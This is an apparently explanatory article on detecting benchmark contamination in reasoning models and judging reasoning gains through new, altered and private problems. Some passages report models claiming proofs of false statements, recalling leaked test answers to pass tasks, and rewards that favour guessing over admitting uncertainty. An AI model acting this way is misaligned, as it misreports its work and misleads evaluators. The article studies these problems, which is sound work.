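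The last two rows of the table show that the test is less reliable after further training. Qwen3-14B's completion rate on MATH-500 fell from 43.6% to 7.4% after fine-tuning and RL, although its pretraining data hadn't changed. The later training may have weakened its memory of the wording, or it may have taught the model to respond to a question instead of continuing it. The further-trained model still answered 24.8% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question. An auditor should therefore run this test on the base model, if the developer has released it.

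### Rewards on freshly generated arithmetic

*Reasoning or Memorization?* then tested whether random rewards would still help on problems that Qwen couldn't have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions from the whole numbers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The collection, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps.

Many answers have long decimal parts, so an all-or-nothing verifier would almost never give a reward. The researchers used a graded one instead:

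r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.5 gets a reward of about 0.75, 210 gets about 0.48, and 0 gets no reward.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a small gain on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never passed its own best of 16.

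The study concludes that Qwen's gains from random rewards on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical ability. The completion results support the claim of contamination, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the gains. Besides being new, its long decimal calculations differ from MATH-500 problems because they leave little room for the problem-solving habits Qwen applies to word problems.

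The study's explanation of the mechanism also doesn't separate memorization from the ability to solve the problem. Under GRPO's clipping, random rewards favour tokens that are already very likely. Answer tokens on MATH-500 typically had high probabilities before training, while those on ten-step arithmetic were often near 50%. But a model can assign an answer high probability because it has memorized the answer or because it can work it out, and clipping would reinforce both. A cleaner experiment would use new word problems that the model already solves with high confidence.

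### Detectors based on token probabilities

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to the text's tokens, so the simplest detectors measure that probability for a test question and its solution. The *loss* detector averages over all tokens, while *Min-K%* averages over only the least probable ones, on the theory that a memorised text has few tokens with very low probability. Both need a threshold, which is hard to set because a model can also assign high probability to predictable texts it was not trained on.

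CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) avoids this problem by comparing the model with itself. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measures the average log-probability of each test item twice, once alone and once after another item from the same test. If the model hasn't seen the test, the extra item usually raises the probability because it shows the style and format. If the model has memorised the test, the extra item adds nothing new and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose probability falls when the extra item is added.

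The researchers tested this on models with published training data. They measured each detector by its *AUC*, or area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a dataset the model was trained on than to one it wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. CoDeC had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for loss and 0.785 for Min-K%. Zawalski and colleagues suggest treating CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning and comparing several models on the same test, because an unseen but very varied dataset can score up to 60%.

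A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. When a model was fine-tuned on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. CoDeC therefore can't distinguish training on a test's exact questions from heavy training on similar ones. The near-perfect AUC also comes largely from whole collections of pretraining text, such as scientific papers. A test of 500 questions scattered across a few web pages may be harder to detect.

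Scores from this method can be hard to interpret. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K, while the older Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both tests, scored 14.9% and 1.3%. They take the difference as a sign of contamination, although Qwen's scores are well below 80% and Pythia is a much weaker model.

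They also made a version of GSM8K that keeps the word problems but redefines the arithmetic operations in each prompt. All five models they tested had CoDeC scores of 0% on it, including Falcon3-3B, which had scored 78.1% on the original. Zawalski and colleagues found that added labels and other formatting changes lower CoDeC scores even for training data, so the zeros may largely reflect the new text in the prompts rather than the absence of the word problems from the training data.

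### Why RL data needs other detectors

A likelihood detector tests whether training has made a particular text more probable. An RL stage has no fixed text to test, because the model learns from its own rollouts. An outsider has the question and the answer, but GRPO doesn't train the model to predict the question, and the rollouts that were reinforced are not public. RL also tends to make a model more confident overall, even on questions it has never seen.

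In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors can identify questions used in RL training. They put half the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions into the RL prompts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and held out the other half. They also used two sets of synthetic logic puzzles, which can't have been in the pretraining data. Across the four tests, a detector based on the likelihood of the model's responses had an AUC of 0.51, Min-K% had 0.49, and the best earlier method had 0.59.

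Their own method, Self-Critique, looks for a model that can't leave a rewarded path. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. The model sees its answer and has to solve the problem in a different way.
3. The auditor records the entropy (uncertainty) at each token of both answers and compares the two sequences.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer one's. If the model was trained on the divisor problem in RL, it may factorise 360 again with the same low entropy even when asked for another method. If it wasn't, its second answer is more likely to have high entropy in different places.

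Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 on Qwen and 0.64 on a DeepSeek mathematics model, which is better than the alternatives but far from reliable. With 15 leaked and 15 unseen AIME questions, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, the method worked better on questions with less sign of contamination from pretraining, so an old leak can make a newer one harder to detect.

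Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look at the model's internal representations, the numbers that each of its layers computes from a question. They generate similar questions, blank out key information such as a number, and take three measurements at each layer:

- how far the representation moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions
- whether it moves in the same direction as theirs
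- how much it varies across paraphrases of the question with the blanks in place

On average, questions from the RL training data moved further and varied less across paraphrases. LaRA combines the three measurements into one score and compares it with scores for questions known not to be in the training data.

LaRA's results varied widely between three publicly released models. Its AUC was 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for Olmo. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it detected 46% of the questions LIMR had been trained on, 19% for Eurus and 4% for Olmo. Self-Critique did better than LaRA on Eurus, with an AUC of 0.70, but its AUC on LIMR was 0.44, which is worse than chance.

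Even these figures may be too favourable. For each model, Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from its training set with 30 from the 2026 AIME. A detector could separate the two groups by source or style without detecting which problems the model was trained on. Plain likelihood should do badly on RL data, yet it had an AUC of 0.73 on LIMR and 0.68 on Eurus, which suggests that the groups do differ in other ways. Splitting one test at random, as Tao and colleagues did with the AIME, avoids this problem.

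The choice of method often depends on how much access the auditor has:

| Method | Access needed | Stages where it has had some success |
|---|---|---|
| Partial question | The model's text output | Pretraining |
| Loss, Min-K% | Token probabilities | Pretraining, fine-tuning |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities for supplied text, and preferably at least 100 test items | Pretraining, fine-tuning |
| Self-Critique | The few most probable tokens at each step of an answer | RL |
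| LaRA | The model's weights, and questions known to be clean | RL |

If a company hides its model's token probabilities and written reasoning, outsiders are left with the partial-question test, which works poorly on finished models.

### Later training can hide a leak

The next training stage may also make a leak harder for all these detectors to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary reasoning data plus half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. Then they ran GRPO on clean questions. Before and after GRPO, they checked whether ten detectors could tell the leaked half of each benchmark from the other half, averaging each detector's score over eight responses per question.

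The leak raised the model's average pass@1 from 38.4% to 47.2%. Several detectors could see it at first, but all ten had a lower average AUC after GRPO. Five of them are shown here:

| Detector | AUC before GRPO | AUC after GRPO on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K%, based on the most probable tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 |
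| Completing a partial question | 0.53 | 0.52 |

LiRA held up best, but it requires knowing what kind of data the developer trained on, which an outsider usually doesn't. The partial-question test failed even before GRPO, probably because fine-tuning had taught the model to write the solutions and not the questions.

Contamination still raised scores after GRPO on clean questions, even though it became harder to detect. The contaminated model scored 45.6%, while a model with clean fine-tuning and the same GRPO scored 40.5%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with one that had no GRPO. When both models have had GRPO, the difference is 5.0 points. In a longer run of 156 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, detection by loss, Min-K% and Max-K% fell to near chance.

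The leak was still detectable after four further rounds of fine-tuning on clean data, so more training alone didn't hide it. GRPO's clipping seems to hide it. GRPO lowered the loss detector's AUC by 0.14 with clipping, but by only 0.02 without it. A simpler method, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, left the AUC about the same. Adding clipping and a related reweighting of tokens to that method cut the AUC to 0.58, and removing just the clipping brought it back to 0.74.

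Wang and colleagues attribute this to a narrowing gap in confidence. Before RL, a contaminated model is more confident on leaked questions than on unseen ones, and the detectors rely on that difference. During RL, the gap narrows because confidence on the unseen questions has more room to rise. Clipping strengthens this effect by limiting the influence of unusual correct answers. Their proof covers only a simplified case in which RL trains on the benchmark questions themselves, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

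Leaks in the RL prompts had much less effect. When fine-tuning was clean and only the RL prompts included the test questions, Qwen scored 39.7%, no better than its 40.5% with clean prompts. These runs were short, so they don't show that the same leak would be harmless over thousands of steps.

A leak at the very end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason well and fine-tuned them only on the leaked halves of the benchmarks, with full written reasoning. One 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Yet LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.66 across the four models, and most other detectors were close to chance. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen halves as on the leaked ones, so detectors had little difference to find. Some of the gain may therefore come from heavy practice on that type of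 question rather than recall of particular ones.

The study didn't test CoDeC, Self-Critique or LaRA. CoDeC might do better on the last kind of leak, because it responds to familiarity with a whole test and doesn't need the leaked half to look different from the rest.

### What a negative result is worth

A developer can rule out most exact copies of test questions by searching its own training data, provided the search covers every stage of training, including questions and solutions written by other models. A search that only matches n-grams (runs of consecutive words or tokens) provides little evidence about paraphrases and none about heavy practice on similar questions. A company's statement that it "decontaminated" its data is therefore useful only if the company also reports the matching rule, the stages searched, the number of items removed and the latest date of the data.

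A negative result from an outsider's detector is much weaker evidence that a question wasn't in the training data once a model has been through RL. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular question was in the RL prompts. If a detector catches 46% of leaked questions and raises 5% false alarms, as LaRA did on LIMR, a negative result lowers that chance only to 36%. At the detection rate for Eurus, the chance falls only to 46%, and at the rate for Olmo it doesn't fall at all. Checking more questions helps only if the detector works on that model, and an outsider usually has no known leaked questions to test it on.

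Positive results can be much stronger evidence. If a base model reproduces the second half of hundreds of test questions word for word but can't do so for newer tests, contamination is by far the most likely explanation. Even then, the result doesn't show how many points of the score came from contamination.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release checkpoints from intermediate stages, where a leak may still be detectable. For a reasoning model, the most useful would be the base model and the model just before its first RL stage. Without these checkpoints, a detector's failure to find a leak should hardly change anyone's confidence in a score on an old public test. The model's performance on questions written after its training data was collected is better evidence.

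## Testing on new, altered and unpublished problems

No model can have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training ended. Evaluators get such questions by waiting for new ones, altering old ones, or writing their own and keeping them private. To judge an RL stage, they should compare the gain on these questions with the gain on the old public test. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests, Open Reasoner Zero gained about 16 points on both the 2024 AIME and the 2025 AIME, which is newer than its base model. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam but almost nothing on the 2025 exam, although a small improvement could go undetected with only 30 problems.

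### Competitions held after a model's release

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year, and their organisers check them for originality. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran each model four times on each problem, usually within hours or days of the contest. Their leaderboard flags scores from models released after the contest.

They also tested whether scores on the 2024 AIME were inflated. The 2024 exam might have been easier than the 2025 one, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. If the score needed to reach the top 1% of students differs by four points between the two years, a model's score should differ by about as much. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Qwen, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for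 HMMT, a less famous contest. Leaked questions are the most likely cause, but a team that used the 2024 AIME to choose its settings would also get an inflated score.

New contests sometimes reuse old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions online of eight 2025 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easy enough that strong models would probably have solved them anyway, but overlap on eight of the 30 AIME problems could affect a weaker model's score.

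A contest also tests a model on new problems only if the model existed before the contest. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four contests from the first half of 2025, but OpenAI released it that August, so the score carries a warning that the model may have seen the problems in training. The published margin of ±2.4 points is probably also too narrow, because it treats 520 answers to 130 problems as independent. For a claim about contests in general, the true margin could be up to twice as wide.

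Later contests leave little doubt that models improved on new problems. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, the best model available beforehand scored just under 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an account of how MathArena has changed, reports that GPT-5.4, released in the same month as the 2026 olympiad, scored 95.2% on it. Scores this high no longer separate the best models, so the MathArena team retired its contests and turned to research papers.

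Its ArXivMath test takes questions with a single final answer from recent papers. A model drafts and checks the questions, and a person reviews them. The team normally adds a new edition each month and retires it after three. The models work on their own computers with mathematical software but no internet access, since a web search could find the source paper. These are the scores on the three most recent editions, each with about 50 questions:

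| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores are almost always consistent between editions from before and after its release. This is reassuring, because a model that had memorised the older editions should do worse on the newer ones. Kimi's fall of 18.5 points in October could easily be due to chance or harder questions rather than memorisation, since the standard error of that change is about 10 points and the other four models' scores also fell by about four points on average.

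A model can score higher on new questions because it has practiced heavily on the same kind of question. The MathArena team demonstrated this by running its own question generator on older papers, which produced almost 6,000 questions. It then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger Qwen model's answers to them. The small model's score rose by 2.8 points on new ArXivMath questions and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of another MathArena test. Such gains are real but may be narrow, and testing on more new questions in the same format can't show how far they extend.

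### Dated programming problems

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) uses the same idea for code. It collects problems from programming contests, records each one's release date, and compares a model's scores on problems released before and after its training data ends. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the problems that the site LeetCode released in May 2023, but almost none of those from September. The score of Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, fell less sharply, from 36.5% on problems released up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

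A drop like Codestral's is ambiguous because later contests also tend to be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) addresses this with control models whose training data ends after the last problem in the test. Since a control could have seen all the problems, a drop in its score at the tested model's cutoff date should reflect difficulty alone. If the tested model falls from 60% to 40% at its cutoff while the control falls from 70% to 58%, difficulty accounts for 12 of the 20 points, and the other eight are a sign of leakage. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not hold if one model is much stronger.

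The analysis covers problems up to April 2025 and uses DeepSeek-R1 as one of its controls, but DeepSeek says R1's pretraining data ends in July 2024. R1 would still be a suitable control for GPT-4o, whose comparison window ends in early 2024, but not for a model with a cutoff near R1's.

Companies now use problems chosen by date in other fields too. OpenAI built a new version of a hacking test for GPT-6 Astra, covering June to August 2026, because exposure to older software flaws could have affected scores on the original version.

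### Changing a familiar problem

Altered problems are available immediately, and the evaluator can choose exactly what to change. The divisor problem could change in several ways:

| Change | New question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many positive divisors does 500 have? | 12 |
| Condition | How many positive divisors of 360 are perfect squares? | 4 |
| Irrelevant detail | A class of 28 pupils lists the positive divisors of 360. How many are there? | 24 |
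| False claim | Prove that 360 has an odd number of positive divisors. | It doesn't |

A model that has memorised "24" fails the first two. Changing 360 to 504 would be a poor test, because 504 also has 24 divisors. Changing the condition is a harder test than changing the number, because a model that has only practised the usual formula will apply it and get the wrong answer.

The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned grade-school problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't reduced the accuracy of some models of that time by up to 65%. Nwadike and colleagues note that generating many controlled variants makes a score depend less on memorised items and narrow training data.

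Models trained with RL have also scored lower on altered problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, a 2025 study, Huang, Guo and colleagues rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the rewritten problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Both models are old now, and the figures don't show how much of the loss came from memorised methods, because the rewritten problems may also be harder.

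A model trained with RL may score lower on altered problems because they are harder or because its gain from training didn't fully carry over. Testing the model from before the RL stage on both sets helps separate these explanations. Suppose, for example, that RL raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on the original problems and from 50% to 55% on the altered ones. The altered problems were harder before RL too, but that doesn't explain why the gain on them was only five points instead of 20. If accuracy on the altered problems had risen to 70%, the trained model would still do worse on them than on the originals, but the whole gain would have carried over. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a study reports only the trained model's drop in accuracy between the two sets.

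Asking a model to prove a false statement tests whether it checks the statement before arguing for it. In the original version of MathArena's BrokenArXiv, models had to try to prove plausible but false statements made by altering true results from recent papers. When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. That version was too easy for GPT-6 Astra, so Dekoninck and colleagues replaced the altered statements with real conjectures that recent papers had refuted. Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses to the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

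That is a large improvement in reliability, but the overall BrokenArXiv score is a poor measure of reasoning. A response earns three points for recognising the falsehood, two for admitting that it has no proof, one for proving a different statement without saying so, and none for claiming to prove the false one. A model that always admitted it had no proof would therefore score 66.7%, and no open-weight model in the study beat that. Astra recognised the falsehood in 46% of its responses, which is better evidence of mathematical ability.

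Altered problems also have a limit that better scoring can't remove. Balunovic and colleagues point out that they still rely on the reasoning patterns of the originals, so a model that has practised the originals heavily may still have an advantage. Altered problems are therefore good at exposing memorised answers, but new problems give stronger evidence that a model can find a method for itself.

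### Keeping the problems private

A private test avoids leaks by never publishing its questions. For GSM1k, an early example from 2024, the company Scale AI had people write more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on them than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

FrontierMath applies the idea to much harder mathematics, using several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians and a program that checks the final answers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The research group Epoch AI runs the test, but OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned and can see the solutions to all but about 50. Many of the contributing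 mathematicians hadn't known about the arrangement.

If that access inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on problems whose solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

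The differences are in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. The ten-point difference in the first row has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a test on a held-out set of this size could easily fail to detect a moderate advantage. The second row is the cleaner test, because OpenAI has the questions for all of Tiers 1 to 3 but neither questions nor solutions for the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on the held-out Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems the model solved over two runs were held out.

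The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, and GPT-6 Astra 97.6% in September 2026. The last score comes from a revised version of the test. Epoch AI published the revision in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The revision raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

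The errors explain only a small part of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been unsolvable, a perfect model would still have scored about 60% on the old version, so a score of 5% there would correspond to about 8% on a test without errors. OpenAI's access to problems doesn't explain the rise either. The revised tier has 41 private problems, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of them. At least 13 of the 20 problems that OpenAI couldn't see must still be in the revised tier, so if the score covers the whole private set, Astra solved at least 12 of those.

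Private problems have other weaknesses. Outsiders can't check them for mistakes, which may be why so many errors lasted so long. The key to solving an unpublished problem may also have been published already. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch permits web searches, and finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but the author meant to test a different skill.

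Tests of factual recall face the same choice between public and private questions, and AA-Omniscience, for example, uses both.

### How a public benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified is an example of how a few years of heavy use can affect a public test. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report and the code from before the fix. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests used to check the result. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older set, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

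In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tests. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task is to add a feature to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so they reject a correct solution that uses any other name.

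The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and each could reproduce details of some of them. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report and the exact repair, including line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged nearly impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't require, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its written reasoning from the release notes of a later version of the software.

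The two faults make each other worse. The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those from the description alone, a model that didn't remember the original repairs could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so models were close to that limit, and remembering the original repairs was one of the few ways left to gain points. OpenAI's probes didn't measure how many points came from memory, but a few extra points at this level are very weak evidence of better coding.

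OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI later audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so the marking still needs to be checked even when the questions are newer.

### Proofs that nobody had

An open problem has no known solution that could have leaked into a model's training data. AI systems settled several such problems in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, a mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In August, OpenAI published results on ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade.

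These proofs are strong evidence of reasoning, because a model can't recite a proof that nobody has written or produce a formal proof in Lean by a lucky guess. They are weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds, because companies rarely announce their failures. OpenAI said each of the ten results cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

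In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested models on a fixed set of problems, so that failures were counted as well as successes. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered important and hard. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, working alone with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. It had no internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, while two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models settled none.

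Further attempts make it unlikely that the two successes against none were luck. Astra settled one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. The six disproofs of the first seem to contain three different arguments, which would be surprising if the model were repeating something it had read. With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra settled three more, including a question that Erdős first posed in 1931. He asked how small the largest number in a set of a given size can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and Astra disproved his conjecture that no set could improve on this doubling pattern by more than a constant factor. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000.

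The proofs may still contain less new thinking than their fame suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed can solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to recognise what is new. This warning limits claims about originality more than claims about reasoning, since human mathematicians also work largely by combining known ideas.

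A proof also doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. Pretraining supplies the theorems and techniques, RL may make the model better at choosing steps and more persistent in trying them, and the software around the model adds tools and memory. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues from other models' work on the same ten problems that a stock of provable but unproved results already existed. If so, part of the achievement was choosing the problems and spending the money. A developer could measure RL's contribution by giving the 68 conjectures to the same model before and after its RL stages, with the same tools and budget. All five models in Adamczewski and Bloom's study were complete systems, so their scores can't show how much each stage contributed.

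Open problems also go out of date as a test, because once someone publishes a proof, later models may train on it. The remedy is to drop every conjecture settled before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest.

### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

A model that does well on new mathematics problems may have improved only at mathematics, and even there its results depend on the task. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, lists GPT-5.5 at 100% on the 2026 AIME and 83.6% on the June edition of ArXivMath. On TCSAlgBench, the model proved only 18.1% of the statements over five runs. The scores aren't directly comparable, because writing a full proof is harder than giving a final answer, but they do show that a perfect contest score is weak evidence of research ability.

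The most direct way to test whether gains in reasoning are broad is to train a model only on mathematics and evaluate it on other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They surveyed more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. They then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The versions trained with RL generally did well in other fields too, while those fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost general abilities. This suggests that the training method matters as well as the subject. However, this is one controlled comparison on one model, and Qwen models have responded unusually well to RL in other studies.

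The benefit of reinforcement learning probably depends on how closely the new task resembles the training task. Careful work over many steps also helps with coding and scientific questions, but not with factual recall, which fits the flat PopQA score of Lambert and colleagues' smaller model.

Released models also have uneven strengths. Epoch AI's *AI in math* combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, against 167 for Fable. A record in mathematics is thus a poor guide to which model is best at programming. The comparison doesn't measure transfer from mathematics, because the companies train their models on different data with different methods. A developer who claims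 that an RL stage improved reasoning in general should therefore report before-and-after scores in fields that the stage left out.

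## Checking whether reasoning training made the model guess more

RL stages usually leave out factual recall, but they can still affect it. Under the usual 0-or-1 reward, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. For example, a model with a 5% chance of naming the right year for Emmy Noether's doctorate gets an average reward of 0.05 by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

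### How the reward works against abstention

Suppose a developer does train on the Noether question. In eight rollouts, the model gives the correct year, 1907, once, gives wrong years four times and declines three times. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. Each abstention therefore gets the same penalty as each wrong year. The five rollouts that name a year have an average advantage of +0.23, so on balance the model learns to name one.

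If none of the eight rollouts gives the correct answer, 1907, the question produces no update. The reward therefore directly discourages abstention only on questions the model sometimes gets right. Any wider effect on factual answers is probably indirect. Because nearly every training problem has an answer and declining is never rewarded, a habit of always answering may spread to questions where the model should decline. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

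### Kalai and colleagues' argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known account of this incentive in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if the training text contains none, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing.

For pretraining, they compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Half the statements in this second task come from the training text, and half are random picks from all plausible falsehoods. The model's own probabilities can do the sorting. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

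err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold.

The proof considers both kinds of sorting mistake. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives it a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the model rejects true statements, it has given them too little probability, and most of the remaining probability goes to falsehoods when valid statements are few compared with falsehoods and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues also show that δ should be small after ordinary pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would predict the text better.

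Birthdays illustrate the result because each has one right date, 364 wrong ones and no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the dates it saw once, but their share is a good estimate of how often the next birthday will be one that never appeared in the text, and a model that has learned to supply dates will supply one for those people too. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts terms that shrink as the data grows. With δ at zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training statements and about 18% for 100 million.

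This result applies to base models that imitate their training text well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know", but it would imitate ordinary text poorly. Later training can move a model toward this behavior, so they then ask why it doesn't move models further.

They argue that under right-or-wrong marking, some guess always has a better expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. Adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't change the incentive much while the main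 leaderboards still reward guessing. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove it either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

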